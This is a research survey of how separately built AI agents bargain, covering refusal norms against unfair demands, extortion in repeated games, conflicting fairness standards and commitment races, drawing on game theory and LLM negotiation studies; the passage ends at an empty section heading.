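Identifying easy targets helps A, and A's mistakes can hurt norm followers. Suppose 2 percent of responders are easy targets, and A has a test that flags 90 percent of them but also 10 percent of norm followers. About 16 percent of the flagged responders are easy targets. If norm followers use the mildest policy in the table, A gains by demanding 8 from everyone it flags and offering 5 to the rest. A tenth of norm followers then face unfair demands, even though the population as a whole is well below the tipping point. They would still be safe if they accepted a demand for 8 only 50 percent of the time.

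The norm also has a free-rider problem. Below the tipping point, proposers offer everyone 5 units, so easy targets do as well as norm followers. If a proposer demands 8 by mistake, an easy target does better, because it gets 2 units while a norm follower using the mildest policy gets 1.2 on average. Agents that copy whoever has earned the most will therefore gradually become easy targets, until proposers start demanding 8 from everyone.

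A commenter on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* made a similar argument about Yudkowsky's lists of deals. The penalty for claiming too much has to be steep enough that a few exploitable agents don't make it worthwhile for everyone else to change their idea of fairness. Without a penalty, a single exploitable agent makes the change worthwhile. Under Armstrong's rule, A can claim that 8 to 2 is fair and still get 5 from every agent that believes in an even split, so it loses nothing with them and gains whenever it meets an exploitable agent. But when two agents that both claim 8 meet, each gets the 2 units that the other considers fair for it, and they waste 6 units. With Yudkowsky's penalty of a tenth of a unit per unit of shortfall, A gets only 4.67 from agents that believe in an even split, so it gains from its claim only if more than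 a tenth of the population is exploitable.

### Reputation and precedent

Nowak and his colleagues studied how such a population changes when successful strategies spread, whether by imitation or by reproduction. In the simplest version of their model, agents play the ultimatum game in both roles and can make only a high or a low offer. Take 4 and 1 units out of 10 as the two offers. Three strategies matter:

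- Low players offer 1 and accept 1.
- Fair players offer 4 and refuse anything less.
- Soft players offer 4 but accept 1.

If agents know nothing about each other's past, the population ends up with only low players. Fair and soft players do equally well among themselves, so their proportions drift at random. Whenever a few low players appear, soft players do better than fair players because they accept low offers that fair players refuse. Soft players are easy targets, and the norm collapses once they make up more than two thirds of a population of fair and soft players. Above that share, a proposer expects more than 9 × 2/3 = 6 units from a low offer, compared with 6 from a high offer.

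The drift reverses if proposers have a little information about responders. Nowak and colleagues assume that proposers who normally make high offers sometimes find out that a responder accepts low ones, and then offer it less. Let *a* be the average reduction. However small *a* is, fair players now do better than soft players when everyone else makes high offers, because a reputation for refusing low offers protects them from this reduction. In a population of only low and fair players, the fair ones take over if their initial share is above (4 − *a*)/10. This threshold is 30 percent if *a* is 1 unit, and 10 percent if proposers have full information and *a* is 3. Random disturbances also favour fairness in the long run, because it takes fewer of them to turn a low population fair than to turn a fair population low.

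In their simulations, 100 players could choose any offer and any minimum they would accept. Each played about 50 rounds per generation in each role, and players with higher payoffs left more offspring, whose strategies differed slightly from their own. A fraction *w* of the population learned of each accepted deal. Proposers offered their usual amount or the lowest amount they knew the responder had accepted, whichever was less, and occasionally tried offering slightly less. When *w* was zero, offers and minimum demands fell almost to nothing. As *w* increased, both approached half the sum. This worked even if two players never met again, as long as others learned of their deals.

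However, the even split arises partly because the simulations exclude players who demand more as responders than they would keep for themselves as proposers. Without this restriction, proposers have to offer almost everything when the level of information is high.

Agents can also settle on a division by following precedent, without judging anyone's reputation. The economist Peyton Young modelled this in 1993 with two populations, such as buyers and sellers. In each round, one agent from each population demands a share. If the two demands add up to no more than the total, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. Each agent looks at a sample of past demands from the other population and makes the demand that would have done best against them, with a small chance of error. Any division can become a convention, but some conventions take more errors to displace than others.

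Suppose every agent looks at ten past demands from the other side. If the convention gives A's side 7 units and B's side 3, an agent on A's side backs down after seeing three mistaken demands for 5, because demanding 7 is then worth only 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 units, less than the 5 it would get by demanding 5. If the convention is an even split, an agent on B's side settles for 3 only after seeing five mistaken demands for 7, so the even split is more stable. But if A's side looks at twenty demands instead of ten, the 7 to 3 convention becomes more stable, because overturning it takes six mistakes and overturning the even split still takes five.

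In Young's model, if errors are rare, the population spends nearly all its time near Nash's division, with each side's bargaining power depending on how many precedents it samples. If A's side samples twice as many as B's side and both value units linearly, A's side gets about 6.67 of the 10 units. A company whose agents have access to a large archive of past deals might get better terms in the same way, even without making threats.

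The long-run convention also depends on what kind of deviations occur. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, replaced random errors with deliberate deviations, which agents make only towards conventions that would give them more, and this can change which convention lasts. A lasting convention may also be inefficient. Dawid and MacLeod (2001), in *Holdup and the Evolution of Bargaining Conventions*, had both parties invest in their relationship before bargaining, as the baker does by paying for ingredients before agreeing on a price. They found that a process similar to Young's does not in general lead to the efficient outcome.

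### Extortion without an announced threat

When the same two agents meet repeatedly, one can extort the other without ever stating a demand. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed this in 2012 for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using what they called zero-determinant strategies. Such a strategy fixes a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. In *Outlearning extortioners* (2023), Chen and Fu describe the method and look for strategies that resist it.

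In their main version of the game, mutual defection pays each player 1 instead of 2, and the other payoffs are the same as before. The extortionate player X enforces

*s*X − 1 = *χ*(*s*Y − 1),

where *s*X and *s*Y are the average payoffs and *χ* is the extortion factor. If *χ* is 2, X always gains twice as much over mutual defection as Y does.

X needs to remember only the previous round. One strategy with *χ* = 2 cooperates with probability 7/9 after both players cooperated and 2/3 after X alone defected, and always defects after Y defected. If Y cooperates in every round, X ends up cooperating three quarters of the time. X then averages 3.5 and Y 2.25, so their gains over 1 are 2.5 and 1.25. Y can't do better against this strategy, because the formula ties its payoff to X's and both are highest when Y cooperates fully. A player that adapts to X will learn to give in, much as a responder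 that takes each offer separately accepts 1 unit out of 10.

Chen and Fu reversed the roles by fixing Y's strategy and letting X adapt. They call Y's strategy unbending if X's payoff falls whenever X increases its extortion factor, so a self-interested X ends up choosing an equal split. Generous zero-determinant strategies are one class of unbending strategy. For example, Y can enforce *s*Y − 3 = 2(*s*X − 3), so whenever the players fall short of full cooperation, Y loses twice as much as X. This formula and the one X enforces together determine both payoffs.

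| Extortion factor *χ* | Y always cooperates: X, Y | Y is unbending: X, Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal split) | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 2 | 3.5, 2.25 | 2.33, 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.2, 1.4 |
| 10 | 4.13, 1.31 | 2.05, 1.11 |

In the last column, X still gets more than Y by extorting, but less than X would get by being fair. If X sticks to an extortion factor of 2, Y gets 1.67 by being unbending, less than the 2.25 it would get by giving in. Being unbending is therefore worthwhile only if X adapts, or if other players learn from what happens to X. Chen and Fu acknowledge that people in experiments sometimes stop resisting, especially when extorters have more power or receive a bonus for winning. They also acknowledge that players with little information about a new partner may not notice the extortion in time.

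Population size matters too. Chen and Fu consider another unbending strategy, which an optimisation algorithm had found in earlier research. Against an extorter with *χ* = 2, it gets 1.5 and the extorter gets 2, so the extorter does better in a population with one of each. But two unbending players get 3 each, while two extorters get only 1 each, and evolution favours the unbending strategy when there are three or more players. In simulations with 100 players and several competing strategies, extorters almost disappeared when selection was strong. An unbending player gets less than an extorter when the two meet but gains from meeting others like itself, so resistance does best where it is already common.

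### Who needs to see the evidence

A norm can't deter unfair demands unless agents can recognise them. In Wolitzky's model, where the responder sees only a noisy signal of each claim, the claimant can take more than the whole surplus, leaving the responder worse off than if it had refused.

If the claimant and responder meet only once, the claimant takes all 10 units in every equilibrium where agreement is possible. The responder gets nothing whether it accepts or refuses, and accepts only if the signal is low enough. It must sometimes refuse, or the claimant would take more than 10. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 7 units, the best such equilibrium leads to agreement 70 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 10 units, this falls to 38 percent. The claimant's assurances that its claim is modest don't help, because it would give them whatever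 it claimed.

Repetition can protect the responder if the claimant also sees the signal. Suppose the rule is that the claimant takes 5 units and the responder refuses whenever the signal exceeds a fixed limit. Each refusal carries some risk of permanent conflict, which discourages the claimant from taking more. Even when the signal exceeds the limit, the responder expects to receive 5 units and would prefer to accept. It refuses because the claimant would see that it had broken the rule, and permanent conflict would follow. If both are patient enough and very high signals are strong evidence of a large claim, this arrangement can support almost any division with little loss.

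If only the responder sees the signal, the arrangement fails. The responder can ignore a bad signal, take its 5 units, and behave as though the signal had been good. It gains by doing this every time, so it always accepts, and the claimant then takes more. Wolitzky proves that the claimant takes everything in any equilibrium where the responder ever accepts, provided both players base their strategies only on the shared history and the responder's current signal. It is not known whether more complicated strategies could protect the responder.

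The practical advice is to make the evidence public. Wolitzky gives the example of companies and governments that conceal cyberattacks to avoid deciding how to respond, which makes future attacks harder to deter. The shared record that helps two AI agents agree on what was demanded also lets others check that a responder refused when the norm required it. Wolitzky also shows that permanent punishments are dangerous when observation is noisy. If a single refusal ends a relationship for good, the probability that the relationship has ended approaches one over time, so agents that never forgive a suspected unfair demand will eventually have nobody left to trade with.

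Even with public records, agents need a way to judge refusals. If every refusal damaged the refuser's reputation, agents would lose reputation for enforcing the norm. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) studies this problem in a different game, where a donor decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to give another agent a larger benefit. The agents don't bargain over a surplus, but they have public reputations, and a norm determines how each decision changes them. Under a norm called Image Scoring, donating is always good and refusing is always bad. Under Stern Judging, donating to a good agent or refusing a bad one is good, and doing the opposite is bad.

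Smit and Santos divided the agents into two groups, one with 90 percent of the population, and the norm for judging dealings within a group could differ from the norm for dealings between groups. Stern Judging could keep cooperation stable, while using Image Scoring within groups made it collapse. If the majority always refuses to donate, the minority has no stable way of cooperating, even among its own members, but a minority that never donates does not have the same effect on the majority.

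A stable norm may still be hard to learn. Smit and Santos simulated 50 agents that started without knowing which strategy was best and learned from their own payoffs over 250,000 interactions. Even when a donation was worth ten times as much to the recipient as the donor gave up, several norms that were stable in theory failed to produce consistent cooperation or left one group worse off. Stern Judging and similar norms came close to the theoretical result. When donations were worth less to recipients, success depended heavily on how many agents began by donating only to those in good standing, regardless of group. A norm for refusing unfair deals might likewise need enough committed followers from the start, because the first agents to refuse lose what they were offered before proposers have any reason to adapt.

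## When separately built agents hold different standards of fairness

A norm of refusing unfair deals works only if its followers agree on which deals are unfair. Suppose half of all agents consider Nash's division fair and the other half insist on equal gains. Even if nobody makes threats or exaggerates, agents from different halves will refuse some of each other's offers. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this problem normative disagreement. It arises when developers separately train agents to follow reasonable but conflicting standards of fairness. The paper expresses each standard as a welfare function, a formula that scores every outcome, with the fairest scoring highest.

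### Why symmetric bargains are easier

In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two agents want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. In the symmetric version, each agent gets a payoff of 3 at its favourite concert, 2 at the other, and 0 if they go separately. They can pick the concert by tossing a coin that both can see, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.5. This coin toss is the solution under the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian standards. It is also acceptable under the utilitarian standard, because the payoffs total 5 at either concert.

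A bargain is symmetric if, for every pair of payoffs the agents can reach, they can reach the same pair swapped. A standard is impartial if its scores don't depend on which agent is which. Stastny and colleagues argue that all impartial standards recommend a fair coin toss in symmetric bargains. The agents still need a shared coin and must both be willing to accept the result, but they don't have to agree on a theory of fairness first.

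In the asymmetric version, Bach gives A 4 units and B 1, while Stravinsky gives each of them 2. Bach is best by the utilitarian standard because it has the larger total, and Stravinsky is best by the egalitarian standard. A coin toss between the two gives (3, 1.5) on average. It is best by the Nash standard because it has the largest product of gains, and by the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard because it gives each agent three quarters of its aspiration payoff. Agents with different standards can now disagree about the coin toss too.

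Impartiality still rules out some outcomes. If one concert gave the agents (15, 10) and the other (1, 11), no impartial standard would rank the second higher, because it would have to score (1, 11) the same as (11, 1), and (15, 10) is better than (11, 1) for both agents. But several reasonable candidates usually remain.

### Different groups of people have different norms

Human bargainers hold different standards of fairness. Werner Güth and colleagues (1982) ran the first ultimatum game experiment, in Germany, and found that some proposers offered near-equal splits and some responders gave up money by refusing offers. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2001) ran the game in 15 small-scale societies. The average offer ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga accepted almost every offer, while the Au and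 Gnau of Papua New Guinea, where accepting a large gift puts the recipient under an obligation, often refused even offers of more than half.

An average over many groups hides this variation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites a mean human offer of 40 percent across 37 studies, which describes neither the Machiguenga nor the Lamalera. If a proposer offering 26 percent met a responder that considers half fair and follows Yudkowsky's refusal rule, the responder would reject about a third of the offers. However, an average offer isn't quite the same as a standard of fairness, because proposers also consider what responders will accept.

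### Agents trained on different standards

Stastny and colleagues tested how conflicting standards affect small learning agents in four repeated games. Two of the games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player gets 1 point for any coin it picks up but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of its colour, so together they do best by leaving each other's coins alone.

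The other two games are asymmetric bargains, namely the asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky and a modified Coin Game with two kinds of coin. The players can collect a Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, while only the player of the matching colour can collect a Disagreement coin. They earn the most in total by always going for Cooperation coins, but one player benefits more from these. A standard that penalises inequality would therefore let the other player take a Disagreement coin now and then without retaliation.

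The agents learned by one of two methods. Under learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), each agent adjusts its policy to account for how the change will affect what the other learns next. Unlike LOLA, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) has an explicit fairness standard. An amTFT agent learns one policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that minimises the other agent's reward, and it switches to the second when it detects defection. The welfare function was either the utilitarian sum of payoffs or an inequity-averse function that subtracts a penalty for the gap between the agents' recent rewards.

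In self-play, an agent meets the partner it trained with. In cross-play, it meets an agent from a separate training run, as it might if another company had built its counterpart. To compare games with different payoffs, the researchers scored each outcome *o* against the disagreement outcome *d* and the best possible outcome *b*:

(*w*(*o*) − *w*(*d*)) / (*w*(*b*) − *w*(*d*))

The normalised score is the highest result across the welfare functions *w* in the experiment. Always choosing Stravinsky scores 4/5 on the utilitarian function but 1 on the inequity-averse one, so it counts as 1. The score measures how much the agents waste, but it doesn't show whether one of them had to accept the other's standard.

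In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually still cooperated. In the asymmetric bargains, cross-play scores fell slightly when both agents had the same standard of fairness and sharply when they had different ones. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, reports the average payoffs from 40 training runs of amTFT in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky.

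| Standards | Training | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian | Together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both utilitarian | Separate | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse | Together | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both inequity-averse | Separate | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | Separate | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When each agent had only one standard of fairness, one kept choosing Bach and the other kept choosing Stravinsky. Neither treated this as defection, so neither punished the other, and they had no other way to respond to the mismatch.

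LOLA agents also failed, although nobody had given them standards of fairness. They averaged 2.69 and 1.34 in self-play but 1.30 and 0.70 in cross-play, about half as much. Almost all self-play runs ended close to (4, 1), (3, 1.5) or (2, 2), so the agents in those runs had in effect settled by chance on a utilitarian, Nash or inequity-averse division. Two companies could therefore deploy agents with conflicting standards without either having chosen one.

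In the asymmetric Coin Game, two amTFT agents scored 0.82 if both were utilitarian and 0.95 if both were inequity-averse. When their standards differed, they scored 0.12 if the first player was utilitarian and the second inequity-averse, but 0.92 the other way round. Stastny and colleagues don't explain this gap, but they did observe that agents in this game sometimes mistook a different impartial standard for defection and punished it. This may explain the gap. If the first player benefits more from Cooperation coins, an inequity-averse second player will take the Disagreement coins it considers its due, and a utilitarian first player will punish it. With the standards swapped, the second player never claims the extra coins that the first would have allowed. On this reading, the conflict does most harm when each agent holds the standard that favours itself. Differing standards leave less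 room for cooperation in Bach or Stravinsky, because the agents have to make exactly the same choice.

These experiments show that the danger exists, but not how common it is. The games are tiny, and the agents knew each other's rewards and couldn't communicate. The researchers also discarded utilitarian training runs that ended in the equal outcome, which kept the two standards distinct. LOLA agents in the asymmetric Coin Game mostly learned to divide the rewards about equally, and they did only slightly worse with agents that had a nominally different standard than with agents that had the same one. So a common training method can sometimes produce compatible agents by itself.

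### Checking for another standard before punishing

An agent that treats every unexpected action as defection will punish honest counterparts, while one that never reacts will go to the wrong concert forever. Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive agents, which can change the norm they follow in response to what they observe. Their version of amTFT has a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single one, and works as follows:

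1. The agent picks a welfare function from its set and plays accordingly.
2. If the other agent's behaviour departs from this, the agent first checks whether the other is merely following a different welfare function. If so, it draws again from its own set.
3. If the other agent is defecting, it punishes, as ordinary amTFT does.

In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents had no accepted standard in common. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the worst pairing's score rose from 0.12 to 0.91 when the utilitarian first player also accepted the inequity-averse function, and to 0.69 when the second player accepted both functions instead. If one agent in Bach or Stravinsky has a single fixed standard, the other can accept more standards without making either agent worse off, and both may gain.

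The method depends on a list of standards written in advance, so it can't help if a counterpart follows a reasonable standard that nobody thought to include.

### The less flexible agent gets its way

A flexible agent avoids conflict by moving to a standard the other agent accepts. If A accepts both welfare functions and B accepts only the inequity-averse one, they will end up following B's. The draft by Stastny and colleagues makes this tradeoff explicit with a simple procedure in which the agents announce which standards they accept before playing. They pick one at random from those they share, and if they share none, A plays by the utilitarian standard and B by the inequity-averse one. The table shows the payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky.

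| | B accepts only utilitarian | B accepts only inequity-averse | B accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A accepts only utilitarian** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **A accepts only inequity-averse** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **A accepts both** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both agents accept both standards, A gets 3 on average and B gets 1.5. But A can then raise its payoff to 4 by accepting only the utilitarian standard, and B can raise its payoff to 2 by accepting only the inequity-averse one. If both do so, they get nothing. This is again a game of Chicken, but the agents now insist on a standard instead of a share. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each accepts only its preferred standard a third of the time, so both get nothing in one game out of nine.

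Flexibility has no downside when agents only need to make the same choice and don't care which. In a bargain, agents can dispute even the random draw between standards, because each would like its favourite to come up more often. An agent that favours its own standard in the draw does better against flexible counterparts, but coordinates less well with agents that favour a different one.

Stastny and colleagues also derive a limit on how well unexploitable agents can do when their standards conflict. Suppose that two utilitarian agents would be in equilibrium with each other, and so would two inequity-averse agents. If a utilitarian A meets an inequity-averse B in Bach or Stravinsky, A can't get more than 2. Otherwise, an inequity-averse agent in A's position would gain by switching to the utilitarian policy against an inequity-averse B, and the inequity-averse pair would not be in equilibrium.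 By the same reasoning, B can't get more than 1. The best result is therefore (2, 1), where each agent gets what the other's standard assigns to it, as under Armstrong's rule. An agent that does better against a conflicting standard must have a policy that others can exploit.

Without a way to coordinate, the agents may fall far short of the limit. If each responds to the other's deviation by permanently minimising the other's payoff, both can end up with no more than each could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent.

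*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) warns that people may bargain more aggressively once they realise that language models tend to concede. In the paper's experiment, people proposed fair trades to each other without any explicit incentive to do so, but they might stop after repeated dealings with agents that extract as much as they can.

### What an honest disagreement costs

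Probabilistic refusal reduces the losses from these conflicts but doesn't eliminate them. In the bargain over three projects, the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard gives A 11.43 units and B 5.71, while the egalitarian standard gives each of them 8. Suppose A follows the first standard, B follows the second, and A makes the only offer. B thinks A deserves 8 units rather than the 11.43 it demands, so B accepts with a probability just under 8/11.43, or 70 percent. The expected payoffs are about 8 for A and 4 for B. If A held a different standard, the results would be as follows, again ignoring B's small safety margin.

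| A's standard | Offer (A, B) | B accepts | Expected payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 8, 8 | 100% | 8, 8 |
| Nash | 10, 6.67 | 80% | 8, 5.33 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 11.43, 5.71 | 70% | 8, 4 |
| Utilitarian | 20, 0 | 40% | 8, 0 |

B's policy keeps A's payoff at 8 in every row, so B bears the whole difference from the egalitarian deal. A has little reason to change its standard, since it expects almost the same payoff under B's. Armstrong's rule would give B 5.71 instead of 4 without lowering A's payoff, but here B can only accept or refuse.

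The outcome also depends on who makes the offer. If B proposes 8 each, A considers 5.71 fair for B and so accepts about 71 percent of the time, which leaves each with an expected 5.71. If the standards are swapped, an egalitarian A offers 8 each to a B that would have settled for 5.71, so B accepts and each gets 8.

Whether B should refuse some Kalai-Smorodinsky offers depends on how many proposers are sincere. Suppose some proposers always offer the Kalai-Smorodinsky division because they believe it is fair, while the rest offer it only if B accepts it every time and otherwise offer 8 each. If B accepts every time, it gets 5.71. If it refuses 30 percent of these offers, it averages 4 from the sincere proposers and 8 from the others. Refusing is better for B as long as fewer than 57 percent of the proposers are sincere.

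### Agents built on language models

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share conventions that agents trained from scratch lack. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), models played Battle of the Sexes, an older version of Bach or Stravinsky with Opera and Football as the options. Eleven of twelve pairings settled mostly or entirely on Opera, which paid more to the model in seat A, even though the model in seat B had the information that Football would pay it more. The convention avoids bargaining failure, but it favours one seat, so it isn't an impartial standard of fairness.

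Models from different developers divide gains differently. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract between a buyer with private information about demand and a seller without it. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40 percent for OpenAI's models, 50 percent for Google's and 70 percent for Alibaba's Qwen models. Across all negotiations, 98.9 percent ended in agreement. The main loss came from delay. Agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and when delay was costly, it used up 21 to 34 percent of the attainable surplus.

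High agreement rates are less reassuring if agents reach them by giving way. The weakest models that Liang and Xu tested accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations. Agents that refused every offer below a fair point would agree less often. The different shares also do not prove that the models hold different standards of fairness, because the patience that the prompts assigned to each agent accounted for 90 percent of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced.

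Affonso found a similar pattern among 25 models from seven developers, whose standards differed without much direct conflict. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent in ultimatum games, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. When models from different developers made simultaneous demands, the demands were mostly between 32 and 51 percent, so two together would seldom exceed the total. But cooperation rates changed between versions, falling from 50.3 to 1.5 percent across several generations of OpenAI's smaller models and rising from 8.3 to 56.8 percent across Google's. Cooperation differs from fairness in bargaining, but if standards of fairness shift in the same way, an update could make two compatible agents incompatible.

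Conflict does appear when developers give agents opposing objectives. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language-model agents bargained on behalf of automated and human-driven vehicles. They agreed in 99 percent of trials when both sides had fair objectives and in 32 percent when both were aggressive. When only one side had a fair objective, they agreed in 84 percent of trials if that side represented the automated vehicles and in 55 percent if it represented the human-driven ones. This gap again shows that it matters which side holds which objective, although an aggressive objective is not a rival standard of fairness.

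Separate development isn't always a disadvantage, however. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports that when goals conflicted most, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together achieved 79.8 percent of the possible joint payoff, compared with 63.7 and 68.2 percent when each played with a copy of itself. Copies can also fail to coordinate even when their standards are the same. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna playing with itself scored only 0.47 to 0.60, where 1 is the best joint outcome, in three kinds of game, including Battle of the Sexes.

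Models can also disagree with the people they represent. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that people cared more about giving everyone equal value, while models more often chose divisions in which nobody would prefer another's share. According to *Fair Like Us?* (2026), when a share meets only a relaxed guarantee of fairness, people accept it about half the time and advanced reasoning models almost never do. Relaxed guarantees matter because indivisible goods often can't be divided exactly fairly. An agent that applied the models' stricter standard when bargaining might refuse compromises that its principal would accept, although both studies tested judgements about divisions, not bargaining.

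### Disagreements about the facts

Two agents with the same standard can still disagree about the fair point, for example because they scale payoffs differently. If A is egalitarian but counts each of B's units as two, it considers (11.43, 5.71) an equal division in the three-project bargain. A Kalai-Smorodinsky proposer would make the same offer, so B can't tell from the offer alone whether A rejects equality or measures payoffs differently.

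The agents may also use different disagreement points. Suppose both want to split the ten-unit surplus equally, and A could give up 1 unit to destroy 4 of B's. If A measures the surplus from where this threat would leave them if carried out, it will offer B 3.5 units. If B measures it from where they would be if both walked away, it will expect 5 and see the offer as extortion. If a refusal leaves both with nothing, B will accept about 77 percent of the time.

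Different beliefs about the world can have the same effect. Suppose a client will pay A for the job, and A must promise B a fixed fee beforehand. A expects the client to pay 8 units and B expects 12. Both consider an even split fair, so A offers a fee of 4 and B wants 6. By B's forecast, A would keep 8 units instead of a fair 6, so B accepts only about 75 percent of the time. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that even arbitrarily capable agents might start from different prior beliefs and so make incompatible demands.

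Some of these disagreements will be dishonest. Stastny and colleagues assumed that the agents know each other's rewards, but separately built agents may have to rely on what they tell each other. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* cites the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that bargaining with private information can't always be efficient. Agents can also misreport their standards of fairness. In Bach or Stravinsky, B gains by accepting only the inequity-averse standard, whether or not its developers care about inequality, and a flexible A will accommodate it either way.

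## Demands fixed before the other side's policy is known

An agent that insists on its own standard gets its way only if the other side can still adjust. Each side therefore has a reason to fix its demand before it knows what the other will do. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each bind a successor agent to demand 60 percent of a contested resource. Because each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Their successors then claim 120 percent between them, and neither can back down. Researchers call this a commitment race.

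### When locking in a demand looks worthwhile

Suppose A is sure to get 5 of the ten units if it proposes an even split, but can instead bind itself to demand 6 without knowing B's policy. If A believes that B will accept the demand with probability *q*, it expects to get 6*q* units, which is more than 5 if *q* is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. If A puts the probability at 95 percent, it expects 5.7 units and commits to the demand. But if B refuses everything below 5, both get nothing, because A calculated correctly from a wrong belief about B and can't change its demand when it finds out.

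Larger demands require less confidence. Demanding 9 looks better than a certain 5 as soon as A puts the chance of acceptance above 5/9.

Now suppose both agents can either lock in a demand for 6 units or wait. If one locks in and the other waits, the one that waited settles for 4. If both wait, each gets 5, and if both lock in, neither gets anything. An agent that expects the other to lock in with probability *r* values locking in at 6(1 − *r*) and waiting at 5(1 − *r*) + 4*r*, so locking in looks better if *r* is below 1/5. Two agents that each put *r* at 10 percent expect 5.4 units from locking in and 4.9 from waiting, so both lock in and end up with nothing.

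If each agent locked in one time in five and both knew it, they would average 4.8 units and clash in one game out of 25. But neither has seen the other's choice, so their beliefs may be very inaccurate, and clashes could be much more common.

### Whether a refusal policy prevents the race

Under Yudkowsky's refusal rule, B accepts a demand for 6 with a probability just under 5/6. A has reason to lock in the demand only if it believes this probability is above 5/6, so it has no reason to do so if it knows that B follows the rule. Some supporters of the rule conclude that capable agents won't take part in commitment races. B's response depends only on the demand and on what A would gain from it, not on when A committed to it, so A gains nothing by committing early. If A does so anyway, about five deals in six still succeed.

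DiGiovanni disputed this in his 2023 essay featuring Clippy and Friendly. He argued that committing to a fair policy solves the problem only if nearly all agents that bargain over high stakes adopt the same fair policy without seeing each other's choice, or if the other side chooses its policy in response to yours. He doubted both assumptions, since an agent that deliberately keeps its own policy independent of the other side's to avoid exploitation can't be confident that the other side will be any more accommodating.

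The argument resumed after DiGiovanni published his agenda in April 2026. A supporter of the refusal rule commented that smart agents would solve the problem if they followed a logical decision theory. Under such a theory, an agent chooses as if it were determining the result of its reasoning wherever others run or predict it. DiGiovanni answered that this makes committing irrational for A only if A knows B's policy. A may have committed while expecting B to follow a different policy.

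The calculation above supports DiGiovanni on this point. If A is 95 percent confident, it commits whether B follows the refusal rule or a fixed threshold, because A's decision depends only on its belief. The rule greatly reduces the damage, but only if one side is still free to respond. If both have already committed to demanding 6, neither can accept the other's terms with any probability.

Another critic pointed out that the target of a threat and the threatener face much the same decision. The target wants to commit to refusing whatever happens, so that threats are pointless, while the threatener wants to commit to threatening whatever happens, so that the target pays. Each policy succeeds if the other side adapts to it, and each side can see that adapting means losing. An argument that the target should ignore the threatener's policy therefore also seems to apply to the threatener, who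 should ignore the target's.

Another difficulty is that supporters of the rule appeal to a decision theory with no settled formal version. When a critic asked for a version that could be used to derive these outcomes mathematically, another commenter recalled Yudkowsky describing this as an open problem.

### Why an agent might choose not to look

Agents that can read each other's programs could apparently avoid the race by reading them before they commit. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni asks why two agents, Alice and Bob, might still make incompatible demands even if they can make fully credible conditional commitments and have overcome the problem of private information. He considers three ways Bob could try to prevent this.

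Bob could look up Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own. But Alice may have written her program to demand more from anyone who looks first, because she takes looking as a sign that Bob intends to adapt. Suppose she demands 5 of the 10 units if Bob commits without looking and 7 if he looks. Looking guarantees Bob a deal but leaves him only 3 units. If he isn't sure what Alice will demand, he does better on average by committing to an even split without looking, as long as he thinks she is more than 60 percent likely to agree. Even if Alice's program can't detect whether Bob looked, she could watch the server herself and lock in a high demand as soon as he visits it.

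Bob could also commit without looking, but write a program that lowers its demand if that demand would clash with Alice's. This gives Alice a reason to demand more from any program with such a clause. The two AIs that want 60 percent have the same problem. Each could promise to lower its demand if the other's is incompatible. But each may make its commitment unconditional because it fears that the other would exploit such a promise.

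Finally, Bob could rely on Alice reasoning as he does, which would make his decision to be fair strong evidence that she will be fair too. DiGiovanni replies that two agents can follow the same decision theory and still reach different decisions, because they may model the problem differently, use different approximations, or have different evidence when they commit.

DiGiovanni argues that none of these methods guarantees that rational agents will avoid conflict, not that they must end up in it. He also questions the usual prediction that rational players will reach a Nash equilibrium, because these agents have a reason to commit before they learn each other's policies.

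One objection is that capable agents would learn to predict each other from experience. DiGiovanni answers that a counterpart's past decisions may have involved much lower stakes, and that the counterpart may since have revised the beliefs behind them. Another objection is that rational agents can predict each other by examining their own reasoning. He thinks it more likely that rational agents fall into several groups and can predict only members of their own group this way.

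### What could favour either side

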